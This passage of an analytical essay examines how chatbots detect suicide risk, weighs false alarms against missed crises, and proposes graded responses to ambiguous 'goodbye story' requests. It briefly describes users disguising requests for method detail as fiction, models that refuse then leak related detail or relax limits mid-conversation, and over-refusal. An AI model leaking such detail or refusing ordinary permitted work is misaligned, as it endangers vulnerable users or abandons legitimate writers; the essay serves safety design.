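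A researcher could combine these methods. Writers would all request the same farewell scene, but their assigned backgrounds would vary in whether they were in crisis and whether they were trying to get withheld material. Clinicians who didn't know the backgrounds would judge the risk, and professional AI testers would judge the evasion. If neither group could do better than chance from the first message, it would be unfair to expect a classifier to. The researcher could then reveal more of the conversation and see when the judgements improved. The writers would be acting, so the results would still need checking against real conversations.

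An evasion score would be useful even if a separate filter checked every reply for dangerous information, provided that a high score could never lower the estimate of risk by itself. Filters miss things, and a disguised request can itself be a reason to worry about someone who has already mentioned suicide. There is still a good argument for giving risk priority, because a system with a reliable filter would rarely need to know why someone asked for dangerous information. It could focus entirely on noticing distress, and it would avoid accusing novelists of evasion.

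It is also unclear how well any of these classifiers would handle fiction. The examples that define MindGuard's "safe" label include metaphors and old traumas but no stories, and novelists have little reason to share drafts with a therapy chatbot. To use MindGuard in a general-purpose assistant, a developer would have to add many harmless farewell scenes to its training data, along with some by writers who were expressing their own intent to die.

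## How many benign users are wrongly flagged, and what does it cost them?

MindGuard wrongly flagged 3.1% of safe messages when set to catch 90% of the unsafe ones. On a widely used chatbot, the same rate would produce far more false alarms than correct flags, because very few users are in crisis.

### One million conversations

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of conversations involving someone at risk and 3.1% of harmless ones. If it screens one million conversations and 1% involve someone at risk, the share that clinicians found in their random sample of conversations with Ash, it flags 9,000 of the 10,000 real cases. It also flags 30,690 of the 990,000 harmless conversations, so about 23% of its flags are correct.

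People use Ash for mental health support, so real cases are presumably rarer on a general-purpose chatbot. If 0.15% of one million chatbot conversations are real cases, the classifier flags 1,350 of those 1,500, along with about 30,950 harmless conversations, so only 4% of its flags are correct.

A second check can greatly reduce the number of false flags. In Sword Health's test on a public set of messages about suicide and self-harm, its pass-gate removed about 84% of the false flags and only about 1% of the correct ones. The lower half of the table applies those figures to the same million conversations.

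| | 1% at risk | 0.15% at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Correct flags | 9,000 | 1,350 |
| False alarms | 30,690 | about 30,950 |
| **Share of flags that are correct** | **23%** | **4%** |
| Correct flags after a second check | about 8,890 | about 1,330 |
| False alarms after a second check | about 4,910 | about 4,950 |
| **Share correct after a second check** | **64%** | **21%** |

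Even with the second check, nearly four in five of the people flagged in the last column are not at risk. The pass-gate was much less effective on the clinician-labelled CRADLE Bench, where it removed only about a fifth of the false flags. At that rate, the share of correct flags in the last column would rise from 4% to 5%.

These numbers are only illustrative, because the rates come from a test that scored single messages. Farinhas and colleagues report that their test conversations averaged 16.9 user messages. If every harmless message had an independent 3.1% chance of a false flag, about 41% of harmless conversations of that length would contain at least one. The real figure would be lower, since false flags probably cluster in the same conversations. The 3.1% rate is also too high for a general-purpose chatbot, because MindGuard's test messages all came from role-played therapy, whereas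 most users of such a chatbot ask about things like recipes or spreadsheets, which should set off very few alarms. The 0.15% is borrowed from OpenAI's estimate for weekly users.

The calculation is more useful for showing how many false alarms extra sensitivity adds. At 95% sensitivity, MindGuard's false positive rate was 5.4%. In the 0.15% column, that setting would catch 75 more real cases and add about 23,000 false alarms, or roughly 300 for each extra person found. Whether that is worthwhile depends almost entirely on what happens to the users who are wrongly flagged.

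### Facebook's search for suicidal posts

Facebook has probably done more than any other company to find suicidal users with software and send them help. It first used a list of words and phrases associated with suicide, but the list wrongly flagged remarks such as "Ugh, I have so much homework I just wanna kill myself" (Facebook, 2018).

The company then trained a classifier on posts that users' friends and relatives had reported, using its reviewers' decisions as labels. The classifier split each post into short chunks and gave more weight to chunks that were common in the posts reviewers had judged suicidal. A second classifier did the same for the comments underneath, because a friend who writes "Are you OK?" is probably taking the post seriously. Another model combined the two scores with details such as the time of day and the day of the week. Facebook later added neural networks, including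 one trained on comments from the most urgent cases, where friends tended to write things like "Tell me where you are".

The comments were a clever source of context. A chatbot has no equivalent, since nobody else is reading the conversation.

If a post scored high enough, a trained reviewer decided whether its author might be at risk. If so, Facebook showed the author support options the next time they opened the site. The most urgent posts got a second review, after which Facebook could call the local emergency services.

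*Ethics and artificial intelligence* (Pawson, Muriello and colleagues, 2018), Facebook's own paper on the programme, describes how the company first handled users' reports, then used AI to prioritise them, and later began searching for posts that nobody had reported. Prioritising can't create a false alarm, because a person has already reported each post, though it can delay the response to a real case that the software ranks too low. Once Facebook began searching for unreported posts, its software could flag people to reviewers when nobody had been worried about them.

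Facebook said it wanted to keep false positives away from its reviewers so that they could reach people quickly. In the example of a million conversations, reviewing the 32,300 flags in the 0.15% column at five minutes each would take almost 2,700 hours, and someone in real danger could be waiting near the end of the queue. A good second check would cut the review time to a little over 500 hours.

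In November 2018, Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, said the company's AI for predicting suicide risk had led to 3,500 reports to emergency responders in the past year, or about 10 a day. According to MPR News' *Facebook increasingly reliant on A.I. to predict suicide risk* (2018), the company wouldn't say how many of these were real emergencies. Davis said that releasing too many details could let people "play games with the system". That is a fair reason to withhold the words the classifier looks for, but its accuracy rate would be of very little use to someone trying to evade it.

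Facebook may not have known the rate anyway. In the law review article *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prediction*, Marks quotes a company spokesperson saying that "most of the time" Facebook did not learn how a check turned out, because first responders usually keep that confidential. Marks also notes that Facebook trained its classifier on the judgements of users and reviewers, so it may have learned to predict which posts look suicidal to other people, a weakness shared by most of the classifiers built since.

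Ethicists have criticised the programme as well. Halsband and Heinrichs (2022), in *AI, Suicide Prevention and the Limits of Beneficence*, argue that Facebook had no moral duty to run it and doesn't deserve moral credit for doing so, although private companies could play an important role under certain rules. Their test for a duty to rescue, taken from a standard work on medical ethics, requires that the action will probably prevent the harm. It is hard to see how a company could meet that condition without finding out what happened after its calls. *Facebook and Suicidal Behaviour*, a research review, concludes that large, well-designed studies are still needed to show whether such algorithms reduce suicides.

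Halsband and Heinrichs also mention a woman whom Facebook had flagged as at risk. A police officer made her have a mental health check even though she repeatedly said she did not intend to harm herself. Her denial doesn't prove that the alert was wrong, since people who are suicidal often deny it, but a person who is telling the truth has no easy way to prove it to the police.

All of this describes the system in 2018, and Facebook has since added a note to its engineering post saying the information may be outdated.

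### Samaritans Radar

In 2014, the charity Samaritans released an app that searched Twitter for phrases suggesting suicidal behaviour. The app emailed people who had signed up for alerts a link to each tweet it found and guidance on how to respond. The charity withdrew the app within a week after a heavy backlash, according to MPR News' *Facebook's suicide prevention tools connect friends, test privacy* (2015).

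The app scanned people's tweets without their knowledge or consent. Mental Health Today's *Facebook 'robot' moderators deployed on suicide watch* reports that many people with mental health difficulties who used Twitter to talk about suicidal thoughts felt this was surveillance and invited strangers to interrupt with uninformed advice. Critics also worried that a stalker or bully could use the alerts to find someone at their weakest.

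Better accuracy would not have resolved these complaints, because an accurate alert could do more harm than a false one if it reached the wrong follower. A developer therefore can't judge a detection system's harm from its false positive rate alone.

### Software that monitors pupils

The best public figures on false alarms come from American schools. The monitoring product Gaggle scans pupils' school accounts for signs of self-harm, violence, bullying and other problems, and alerts school officials. According to an Associated Press investigation carried by MarketBeat, companies don't disclose their false alarm rates, so outsiders learn them only when a school keeps its own records.

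Gaggle sent the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in 10 months, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, according to an Associated Press analysis reported by the Lawrence Journal-World. More than 200 of those false alarms, about a quarter, came from homework.

If about a third of the alerts were justified, Gaggle did much better than the 4% in the million conversations. But the comparison favors Gaggle because it looks for many kinds of trouble, which together are much more common than suicidal intent. The company also says that trained staff screen out false positives before a school hears about them, according to the AI Incident Database, so the 1,200 alerts had already passed a second stage. (A lawsuit by Lawrence students alleges that outside contractors do this screening.) "Nonissue" is also a school official's opinion, and an official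 could dismiss a poem that a psychologist would have asked about.

In Vancouver, Washington, nearly 2,200 pupils were the subject of an alert in a single year, about 10% of the district's enrolment. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* describes one of them, Bryn, a pupil at an arts school whom the principal's office called in over a short story with a mildly violent scene. She said she was glad the school was being safe but thought it "can be a bit much". The article also describes a counsellor at another school in the district who defended the alerts, even false ones, because they gave her a reason to meet pupils she didn't know. Both have a point. A conversation with a friendly counsellor does a pupil very little harm, and Bryn's trip to the principal's office probably caused her only some embarrassment.

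Fortune (2025) reports that in Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. That is about one for every seven alerts, all under a state law for people who may be a danger to themselves or others. Hospitalisation may have saved some pupils' lives, but the figures don't show how many needed it. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, said that many children remember involuntary examination as "a really traumatic and damaging experience".

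Monitoring also creates records that can leak. According to the Associated Press' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*, reporters who requested documents from the Vancouver school district accidentally received almost 3,500 sensitive, unredacted ones, which anyone with the link could read. A pupil whose story set off a false alarm could therefore have it read by strangers as well as the principal.

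The companies see the software as a way to help understaffed schools. In an Associated Press report carried by WPLN, an executive at Lightspeed Systems, which also makes monitoring software, said the software lets these schools "be proactive rather than punitive".

The Lawrence students' lawsuit was still ongoing in September 2026. Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that a federal judge ordered the district that summer to pay more than $113,000 of the students' legal fees for breaking the state's open records law. The order didn't settle whether the monitoring itself is legal.

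### Who gets the false alarms

People who write about death for innocent reasons will get a disproportionate share of false alarms, because the subject can trigger them. The homework alerts in Lawrence and Bryn's story suggest that young writers are among those affected. Training a classifier to catch disguised requests can make this worse, as the *Reflect-Guard* experiment showed.

People who have survived a suicide attempt risk being wrongly flagged because describing their past can involve the words a classifier looks for. Farinhas and colleagues warn that general-purpose classifiers may treat a mention of past self-harm like a statement of current intent. People can make the same mistake. If a man who once attempted suicide posts gloomy song lyrics, a friend who knows his history may report the post, even though it would have worried nobody if someone else had posted it.

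Bereaved people can write about suicide without being at risk themselves, or at least without saying so. OpenAI's moderation endpoint did badly on mentions of suicide without personal risk in the psychiatrist-labelled Reddit test. These users are hard for any classifier to categorize, because a woman writing about her brother's suicide is probably not suicidal, but her loss is a good reason to ask how she is.

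Clinicians and researchers are more likely to have a harmless request refused than to get a visit from the police. How often this happens depends heavily on the product. The GPT-5 models answered the very low-risk questions about suicide that Ash nearly always avoided. That result doesn't show how the GPT-5 models respond to a harmless story, which is a harder test.

Teenagers often joke about suicide, as the phone records of high-risk adolescents showed, and they use slang that adults misread. People who speak a dialect or a less common language may also be misread. Facebook acknowledged that it had more training data for some languages than for others, and said it was using the larger collections to help classify posts in languages with little or no data. It published no error rates by language, so we can't tell whether some speakers got more false alarms or more missed crises. A classifier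 not trained on local expressions could mistake an idiom for exhaustion for a threat, and would probably miss a euphemism for suicide.

A developer who reports only one false positive rate for all users can't rule out that the rate is 1% for most users and 20% for poets, or for teenagers who write in a particular dialect.

### A chatbot that stopped inviting people to talk

A system can penalise someone for mentioning suicide without flagging them. Sentio described OLMo-2-32b, an open-source model from the Allen Institute for AI, as withdrawing from its users. Judd, Vaz and colleagues tested the model with 43 American therapists and trainees, who played fictional clients, in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*.

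Each client sent seven messages, each introducing one established risk factor for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Four factors were about the past: a psychiatric hospital stay, a suicide attempt, suicidal thoughts and non-suicidal self-injury. The others were a stressful event, hopelessness and a diagnosis of depression. The researchers wrote five clients with the factors in different random orders, and the therapists put the messages into their own words. After each reply, the therapist recorded whether the model had named the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the client to seek help, given a specific resource and invited the client to keep talking. This produced 829 labelled replies.

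OLMo's replies nearly always expressed empathy and told the client to seek some kind of help. They included a specific resource 41% of the time and an invitation to continue only 14% of the time. Invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. When the client disclosed self-injury in the seventh message, the estimated chance of an invitation was 0.8%, about a sixth of the chance when the disclosure came in the first message.

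Over the same messages, the model became more likely to acknowledge the risk, with the odds rising by 62% for roughly every two messages, so it didn't seem to be missing the danger. To the client, the chatbot would have seemed to understand more as the conversation went on, but to be less interested in hearing the rest.

Judd and colleagues interpret this as withdrawal in response to risk, which is plausible, but their design can't separate the effect of risk from the effect of conversation length. Each of the seven messages added a risk factor, so risk always rose with length. In a long conversation about gardening, OLMo might also stop inviting people to continue. A comparison group of clients who sent seven ordinary messages would have separated the two effects.

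The results also come from one model, about as capable as GPT-4o mini, and from 5 of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors. Only one therapist labelled each reply. Newer commercial models may behave quite differently, and the study didn't measure how real users feel when the invitations stop.

If the pattern holds elsewhere, it would affect people who are not in danger as well as those who are. An attempt survivor who is now well could truthfully send most of those messages while explaining her life to a chatbot. She would get sympathy, a suggestion to seek professional help, and less and less encouragement to keep talking.

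### When a false alarm teaches people to hide

Farinhas and colleagues argue that needless escalation damages trust and makes people less willing to disclose. Marks made a similar argument about Facebook, telling NPR that people who fear a visit from the police might avoid honest conversations about suicide. An opinion piece in News From The States asks whether pupils monitored by Gaggle will learn to keep their emotions to themselves instead of confiding in a trusted adult.

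None of them measured this effect, but it very likely exists. Some therapy clients hid suicidal thoughts for fear of being hospitalised, even though they had good reason to trust their therapists.

If false alarms make people hide their distress, they also cause missed crises. In the 0.15% column, raising sensitivity from 90% to 95% identifies 1,425 of the 1,500 people at risk instead of 1,350, but it also produces about 23,000 more false alarms. Some of the people who hear about those false alarms will be at risk themselves. If just over 5% of the people at risk stopped writing about suicide as a result, the whole gain would disappear.

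Account penalties are the clearest example of a response that shouldn't follow a weak flag. An app that suspended accounts after one flag would, in the 0.15% column, shut out about 23 harmless users for every person at risk. It would also cut the person at risk off from whatever support the chatbot had been giving them. Requiring repeated flags would spare people who set off the filter once by accident, but not a novelist who keeps setting it off while working on the same book all month.

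Marks lists further harms when a false alarm reaches a doctor or the police. A doctor might take a patient off a useful painkiller over a supposed overdose risk. An unnecessary hospital stay would put suicidal thoughts on the patient's permanent record. He also notes that suicide risk is higher just after people enter or leave psychiatric hospital. This is weak evidence that hospitals cause harm, since people usually go there because they are already in danger.

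Calling the police to help someone in distress can get that person killed. In 2014, Jason Harrison's mother called the Dallas police for help taking him to hospital for psychiatric care. He came to the door holding a small screwdriver, and two officers shot and killed him. His mother made the call, not a classifier, so the case isn't evidence of how accurate software is. But the more often software calls the police, the more people it will expose to the same danger, including people who were never suicidal.

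### When false alarms are worth it

The case for accepting many false alarms is strong, because a missed crisis can end in death and a helpline banner takes a second to dismiss. A lawsuit filed in November 2026 alleges such a missed crisis. According to *Emma v. Google* (2026), a summary by the claimant's lawyers at EdTech Law Center, Google's Gemini helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide over several months on a school laptop, without any alert to her school or parents. The claims are untested, but if they are even roughly true, most parents would gladly have accepted several false alarms to get one real one.

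How many is too many depends on the response. Acting on every flag does more good than harm if:

benefit to a person at risk ÷ harm to a person who isn't > false alarms ÷ correct flags

For each person at risk who is correctly flagged, about 3.4 people are wrongly flagged if 1% of conversations involve someone at risk, and about 23 if 0.15% do. Showing a banner is easy to justify even at the lower rate, as long as it does people at risk some good, because it does almost no harm to everyone else. A forced hospital stay is much harder to justify, since it can seriously harm someone who didn't need it, and at the lower rate 23 such people would be hospitalized for each person who might have needed it.

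Most people at risk don't die by suicide, so the benefit is also smaller than the phrase "a missed crisis can be fatal" suggests. Among the Stockholm emergency patients who scored above the screener's cut-off, about 1 in 100 died by suicide within a year. If the 1,350 people correctly flagged in the 0.15% column faced the same risk, about 13 of them would die within a year. Sending the police to everyone flagged would mean more than 32,000 visits to try to save some of those 13. Few of the other people at risk need the police, although they do need help.

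The researcher Greg Simon likens a false suicide alert to a false warning from a car's blind-spot sensor, where the driver waits a moment before changing lanes and loses almost nothing. Marks thinks this comparison may be right when the response to an alert is mild, such as a referral to a counselling centre, but badly wrong when the response is a visit from the police.

People who might receive such alerts seem to make a similar distinction. In *Views of People With Psychosis About Algorithm-Based Relapse Prediction and Data Sharing*, researchers asked people about software that would warn their clinicians of a possible relapse. Those who expected a human to supervise the alerts and gather more information before acting tended not to mind false ones. "I can tell them that I'm fine," one said. But they were imagining a phone call from a mental health team that already knew them, and a chatbot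 user flagged in the middle of the night may have no such team to call.

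## What should a system do when it cannot tell?

A chatbot often can't know whether a request for a goodbye story comes from a novelist, someone in crisis or someone trying to get round its rules. It can still respond suitably to all three by staying in the conversation, asking plainly about suicide, withholding practical detail about methods and offering help without accusing anyone.

These responses do little harm when they reach the wrong person. A novelist who has to answer "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" loses a few seconds, and asking doesn't seem to make people suicidal. Leaving out method detail barely affects a farewell scene and keeps the detail from anyone who wanted it for another reason. Someone testing the filter gains nothing from a chatbot that keeps talking kindly but won't supply the detail.

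People with no clinical training already do something similar. Saltz and Leibowicz describe QPR (question, persuade, refer), in which members of the public learn to ask someone about self-harm, persuade them to seek care and direct them to it. One person the researchers consulted suggested that chatbots could do the same. The comparison works because someone using QPR doesn't have to be sure that a person is suicidal before asking.

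A chatbot also has to explain what it is leaving out. If it accuses the user of trying to get round its rules, it insults a novelist and may shame someone in crisis into silence. It could instead say that it leaves practical details about suicide out of stories for everyone, which is true whoever is asking.

### The goodbye story

If a user wrote an hour ago that nobody would miss them and now asks for a story in which a character says goodbye to everyone, the chatbot could say that it would like to help, mention the earlier remark, and ask whether any of the goodbye is the user's own and whether they are thinking of killing themselves. It would then choose its next step based on the answer.

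| The user's answer | What the chatbot does next |
|---|---|
| "No, I was just upset about a bad review. This is for chapter 12," followed by details of the plot | Writes the scene without method detail and stays alert to later remarks |
| "No. Just write it" | Starts with another part of the story, such as a friend who notices that something is wrong, and leaves the offer to talk open |
| "I don't know. Maybe a bit" | Puts the goodbye aside and asks about the thoughts, any plan and who is nearby |
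| "Yes" | Leaves the story, asks whether the user might act soon, and helps them reach a person they trust, a crisis line or, if the danger is immediate, emergency services |
| No answer, only another request for practical detail | Withholds the detail, says so plainly and asks about suicide again without guessing at the motive |

The second row is the hardest because the user may be an impatient novelist or may be lying. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who was having active suicidal thoughts when he told a chatbot that he was a student doing research and wasn't suicidal. But if a chatbot disbelieves every "no", users have no reason to answer honestly, and if it repeats the question after every message, most will stop answering. A reasonable compromise is to accept the answer and ask again if the user later says something that conflicts with it.

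A "yes" doesn't always mean an emergency. Someone who has had suicidal thoughts for years and has no intention of acting may mainly want to talk about tonight. The chatbot can find this out by asking what a clinician would ask, but it shouldn't present the answers as a diagnosis or a prediction.

Restricting part of a task is hard because a chatbot has to check everything it writes against the restriction, not just the sentence the user asked for. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, describes replies that refused an explicit request and then gave closely related practical detail. Most of the replies were about illegal drugs, and many actively discouraged drug use. A chatbot could make the same mistake in a story by declining to describe a method and then describing the preparations for it.

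### Matching the response to the evidence

The same principles can guide a whole system, including its classifiers and human reviewers. The table below is a proposal based on clinical practice and the harm false alarms can do. Nobody has tested it as a complete system.

| Evidence | Response | Cost to someone who isn't at risk |
|---|---|---|
| A dark theme and nothing else | Continue, without method detail | Almost none |
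| An ambiguous remark, or a character whose life resembles the user's | Ask | A moment of awkwardness |
| Several such signs, or an unclear answer | Keep asking, and show crisis resources | A banner to dismiss |
| Stated suicidal thoughts, or repeated requests for practical detail | Restrict the part of the task that could do harm, and keep offering support | A delayed or incomplete scene |
| A stated plan or intent, or signs that the person may act soon | Help the person get urgent support, and send the conversation for human review | A stranger reads a private conversation |

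Each response adds to the ones above it, so the chatbot should keep talking to a user whose conversation goes to a reviewer. Repeated requests for practical detail are a reason to restrict the task, but not to withdraw support. The order can vary. A banner beside the chat interrupts a novelist less than a question does, so a company could reasonably show the banner earlier.

A mild response needs less evidence because it does less harm when it is wrong. Weighing benefit against harm, as with false alarms, gives the lowest probability of risk at which a response is worthwhile:

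minimum probability = harm to a person not at risk ÷ (harm to a person not at risk + benefit to a person at risk)

Suppose a banner does 1 unit of harm to someone who doesn't need it and 50 units of good to someone who does. It is worth showing if the chance that the person needs it is above about 2%. If alerting a friend does 25 units of harm in the first case and 100 units of good in the second, the chance has to be above 20%. These units are invented, but they show how far apart the thresholds can be. In the example of a million conversations, where 0.15% involved someone at risk, 4% of the flags were correct, which would justify the banner but not the alert. After a good second check, 21% were correct, which would just barely justify the alert.

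The benefit of a response should include only the good it does beyond what milder responses would achieve. If a question from the chatbot has already persuaded someone to call their sister, alerting the sister does very little extra good.

Method detail doesn't need a threshold at all, because a chatbot should withhold it from everyone.

### OpenAI

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse the unsafe parts of a request and respond cautiously to the rest where it can, an approach it calls "safe completion". OpenAI says that in sensitive conversations ChatGPT may calm the situation, refuse harmful details or suggest a safer alternative. Under this approach, ChatGPT could discuss the feelings of the character in the goodbye story without supplying anything the user could act on.

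ChatGPT also uses earlier messages and, in rare high-risk cases, notes from earlier conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports tests in which typically no single message reveals what the user intends. GPT-6 Astra did significantly better than earlier models on all of them. It was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental warnings. Reporting both is useful because a company can easily improve one at the expense of the other. But OpenAI built and scored the tests itself.

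In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 model gave acceptable replies in 93.3% of difficult conversations about self-harm intent, up from 87.4% for the August version. OpenAI chose hard cases, so these rates don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use, and they are more than a year old.

OpenAI can also alert parents who have linked their account to a teenager's about signs of acute distress, and adults can choose a trusted contact to be notified. According to OpenAI, the contact has to accept the role within a week, and either person can end the arrangement at any time. Before the contact is notified, ChatGPT encourages the user to reach out to them directly and suggests ways to begin, which gives the user a chance to ask for help in their own words.

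### Anthropic

Anthropic's helpline banner also appears for fiction that centres on suicide. The banner doesn't replace the conversation, because Anthropic instructs Claude to remain supportive when users express distress. Anthropic tells users that whether they use the resources won't affect their account. This approach is sensible for fiction because the system can offer help without first deciding whether a goodbye in the story is real.

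The banner may also link to a digital safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit that makes free mental health tools. The plan takes about five minutes to make and covers warning signs, coping strategies, people to contact and ways to make one's surroundings safer. Koko doesn't see the user's conversations with Claude. Anthropic recommends making the plan at a steadier moment, so it may suit the person who answered "maybe a bit" better than someone about to act.

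Anthropic publishes more error rates than OpenAI or Google. Its results for suicide and self-harm on Claude Fable 5.1 are:

| Test | Model alone | With the instructions used on Claude's website |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies to single requests that pose a potential risk | 99.3% | 100% |
| Refusals of single harmless requests | 0% | 0.45% |
| Longer conversations that Claude handled appropriately throughout | 60% (± 14 points) | 94% (± 7 points) |

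The model did far worse in longer conversations, although a single poor reply failed the whole conversation. The written instructions cut the failure rate from 40% to 6%. A developer who builds an app on Claude without similar instructions could therefore end up with a much less safe chatbot than the one on Claude's website. The instructions also made the model refuse about 1 in 220 harmless requests.

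Anthropic's tests of longer conversations check whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing, as well as whether it refuses or reveals too much. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 86% on these tests in December 2025, also without special instructions. This doesn't prove the newer model is worse, because Anthropic has kept updating its tests. In 2025, Anthropic also published scores for single messages that were clearly risky or clearly harmless, but not for the ambiguous group, which included fiction and indirect distress. Those scores would have been the most useful for the goodbye story.

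In another 2025 test, Anthropic took real conversations in which older models had sometimes responded badly and had newer ones continue from the middle. The share of appropriate replies was 91% for Opus 4.5 and 73% for Sonnet 4.5, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. Being able to recover matters because a chatbot may write half of the goodbye before it detects that the character is the user.

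Anthropic's experts found that the model behind Fable 5.1 was more likely than its predecessor to ask users directly about suicidal thoughts, and to distinguish these from urges to self-injure. But it also sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, or agreed too readily with a user's fears about seeking help. Anthropic partly fixed these problems by changing Claude's instructions before release.

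Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, also tested Claude. It praised the crisis resources but found that Claude couldn't reliably choose between giving information, listening and referring the user to someone else. It recommends that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support. Anthropic doesn't allow users under 18.

### Google

In February 2026, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, Google's Gemini responded to messages it classified as likely to involve suicide or self-harm by showing crisis resources without continuing the conversation. This protects the company in one sense, because the chatbot can't say anything harmful if it doesn't continue the conversation. But a user who had just taken the risk of speaking got a phone number and no reply to what they had said.

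Google announced a different approach in April. *An update on our mental health work* (Jones Bell and Richardson, 2026) describes two levels of response. If a user may need mental health information, Gemini shows a panel headed "Help is available". If it recognises a potential crisis, it shows a simpler panel from which the user can call, text or chat with a crisis line. The option to contact the crisis line then stays visible for the rest of the conversation, and Gemini's replies encourage the user to seek help. The announcement gives no error rates.

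KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* (2026) reports that the change came as families accused Google and its rivals of designing chatbots that led users to self-harm. Under that pressure, Google could have made Gemini refuse more often. Keeping the conversation open was probably the better choice, provided Gemini detects when a story it is helping with is no longer only fiction.

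### Should a chatbot help with dark fiction once distress is visible?

The best argument for helping with the story is that fiction may be the only way someone can talk about suicide. In *Chatbots and Suicide* (Speaking of Suicide, 2025), the clinical social worker Stacey Freedenthal argues that treating suicide as a forbidden topic encourages secrecy and can make people feel rejected. After a refusal, the user may hide the next hint more carefully. Depressed people also write novels, so visible distress doesn't prove that a dark scene is about the writer.

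OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, makes a related argument about freedom. Freedenthal quotes the company's internal phrase, "Treat our adult users like adults". An adult who wants to write about death after a terrible week has a reasonable claim to do so without first proving they are well.

The argument against helping is that a chatbot can't tell whether writing the story relieves the user's distress or helps them prepare for suicide. A moving goodbye in which everyone understands and forgives the character could make death seem more acceptable to a person who already feels like a burden. The user could also copy it out as a real suicide note. A novelist who is refused can still write the scene themselves, whereas helping the wrong person could lead to a death.

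Current models also have trouble helping with only the safe parts of a request. Transluce found support and harmful help in the same reply. Anthropic's reviewers, looking at several kinds of harm, found that the model behind Fable 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. They had noted a similar weakness in Claude Opus 5 when requests were framed as fiction or role-play. If a model tends to relax its limits over a long conversation, even starting the story is riskier than it looks.

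The case for helping is more convincing than the case for caution in nearly every part of the story except the goodbye. While it is unclear whether the user is at risk, a chatbot can talk about who the character is, what they can't say to their family, or what happens when somebody finds out how they feel, but decline to polish the goodbye for now. This delays a novelist, but it gives a person in crisis a way to keep talking. No trial seems to have tested whether writing such stories with a chatbot helps or harms people, so a company that chooses this compromise should treat it as a cautious guess.

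The dispute is sharper when the user is a teenager. Altman said in 2025 that OpenAI was training ChatGPT not to discuss suicide with users under 18, even in fiction. Adam Raine's death makes that rule understandable. But some of the girls in the Dutch study had expressed suicidal thoughts in diaries and stories, and a chatbot that rejects every story about suicide could close off one of the few ways a teenager is willing to talk about it. A better rule for teenagers would have the chatbot decline to write the scene, ask the teenager about it, and help them tell an adult.

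### Should anyone else be told?

The best argument for notifying someone comes from cases like that of Sophie Rottenberg, who confided only in ChatGPT. An alert could reach a friend in time for them to sit with the person or drive them to a hospital, which a chatbot can't do. Social connection also protects people against suicide, and someone who feels like a burden may badly underestimate how much their friends want to know.

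The best argument against automatically notifying other people is that people who fear being hospitalised may stop talking. Freedenthal quotes a woman who had lost her partner to suicide and credits ChatGPT with saving her life. She said that being able to say openly that she was suicidal, without anyone calling the police or alerting anyone else, was integral to her survival. She might have told ChatGPT nothing if it had notified other people automatically.

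Hers is only one account, and someone saved by an unwanted alert might be just as grateful. Freedenthal also mentions a study in which 3% of participants said, without being asked about suicide, that a chatbot had stopped them from attempting it. This suggests that some people could lose a source of help if they stopped confiding in chatbots, though we can't know from the study what would have happened without one.

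An alert can also reach the wrong person. A parent may be contributing to a teenager's distress, and a friend may panic and call the police. OpenAI acknowledges that, even with trained reviewers, a notice may not reflect exactly what the user is experiencing.

Advance consent answers much of this objection for adults. A user who chose a contact while feeling well has already decided who should know when they are struggling, and the notice includes none of the conversation. But people who are determined to hide their thoughts may never choose anyone. OpenAI introduced the feature more than a year after Rottenberg died, so we can't know whether she would have named her best friend.

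Overriding an adult's refusal needs much better evidence than a classifier can provide, so an optional contact seems the right default. The case for telling parents is stronger, because they are responsible for a child's safety and a 13-year-old may not be able to arrange help alone. But Altman described notifying parents or the authorities when a young person reveals suicidal thoughts, a lower threshold than the "acute distress" in OpenAI's later description. At that lower threshold, a teenager with passive suicidal thoughts could set off an alert by answering honestly. The chatbot should tell young users in advance what will lead to an alert, just as a good therapist explains the limits of confidentiality.

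Companies have been much more reluctant to involve the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it wasn't referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, because of how private these conversations are. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that did so as of February 2026.

### Do crisis-line referrals work?

Most of these systems eventually direct the user to a crisis line, but the evidence that this helps is incomplete. Anthropic says on its help page that studies consistently show crisis counselling reduces distress. That is a good reason to offer a helpline, but those studies concern people who used one. A user who is shown a banner still has to notice it, decide to make contact and get through to a person, which Anthropic acknowledges sometimes involves a wait when demand is high.

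Tests of chatbots mostly measure the first step. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a review published by the app maker Veisund, reports that one consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. Fourteen scenarios are too few to estimate the rate reliably, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 58%. The review also reports that none of 29 mental health chatbots met a full standard for responding to a crisis.

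Even a perfect score on such tests wouldn't show that users got help. ChatGPT referred both Adam Raine and Sophie Rottenberg to support, and both later died. A man who commented on Freedenthal's article wrote that relatives had called the police on him, and that when he turned to Gemini, it just gave him a hotline that "only exists to absolve people of guilt". His comment describes well how a referral can feel when it comes instead of a reply, though one angry comment isn't evidence that referrals fail.

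Saltz and Leibowicz cite evidence that for adolescents with depression and anxiety, a "warm handoff", in which a provider directly connects the patient to further care, works significantly better than an electronic referral. They also point out that telling someone to call 988, the American crisis line, isn't a safety plan. It is uncertain whether a chatbot can provide a warm handoff, but it could at least ask what would make calling difficult, help the user prepare a first sentence and stay in the conversation while they try to call.

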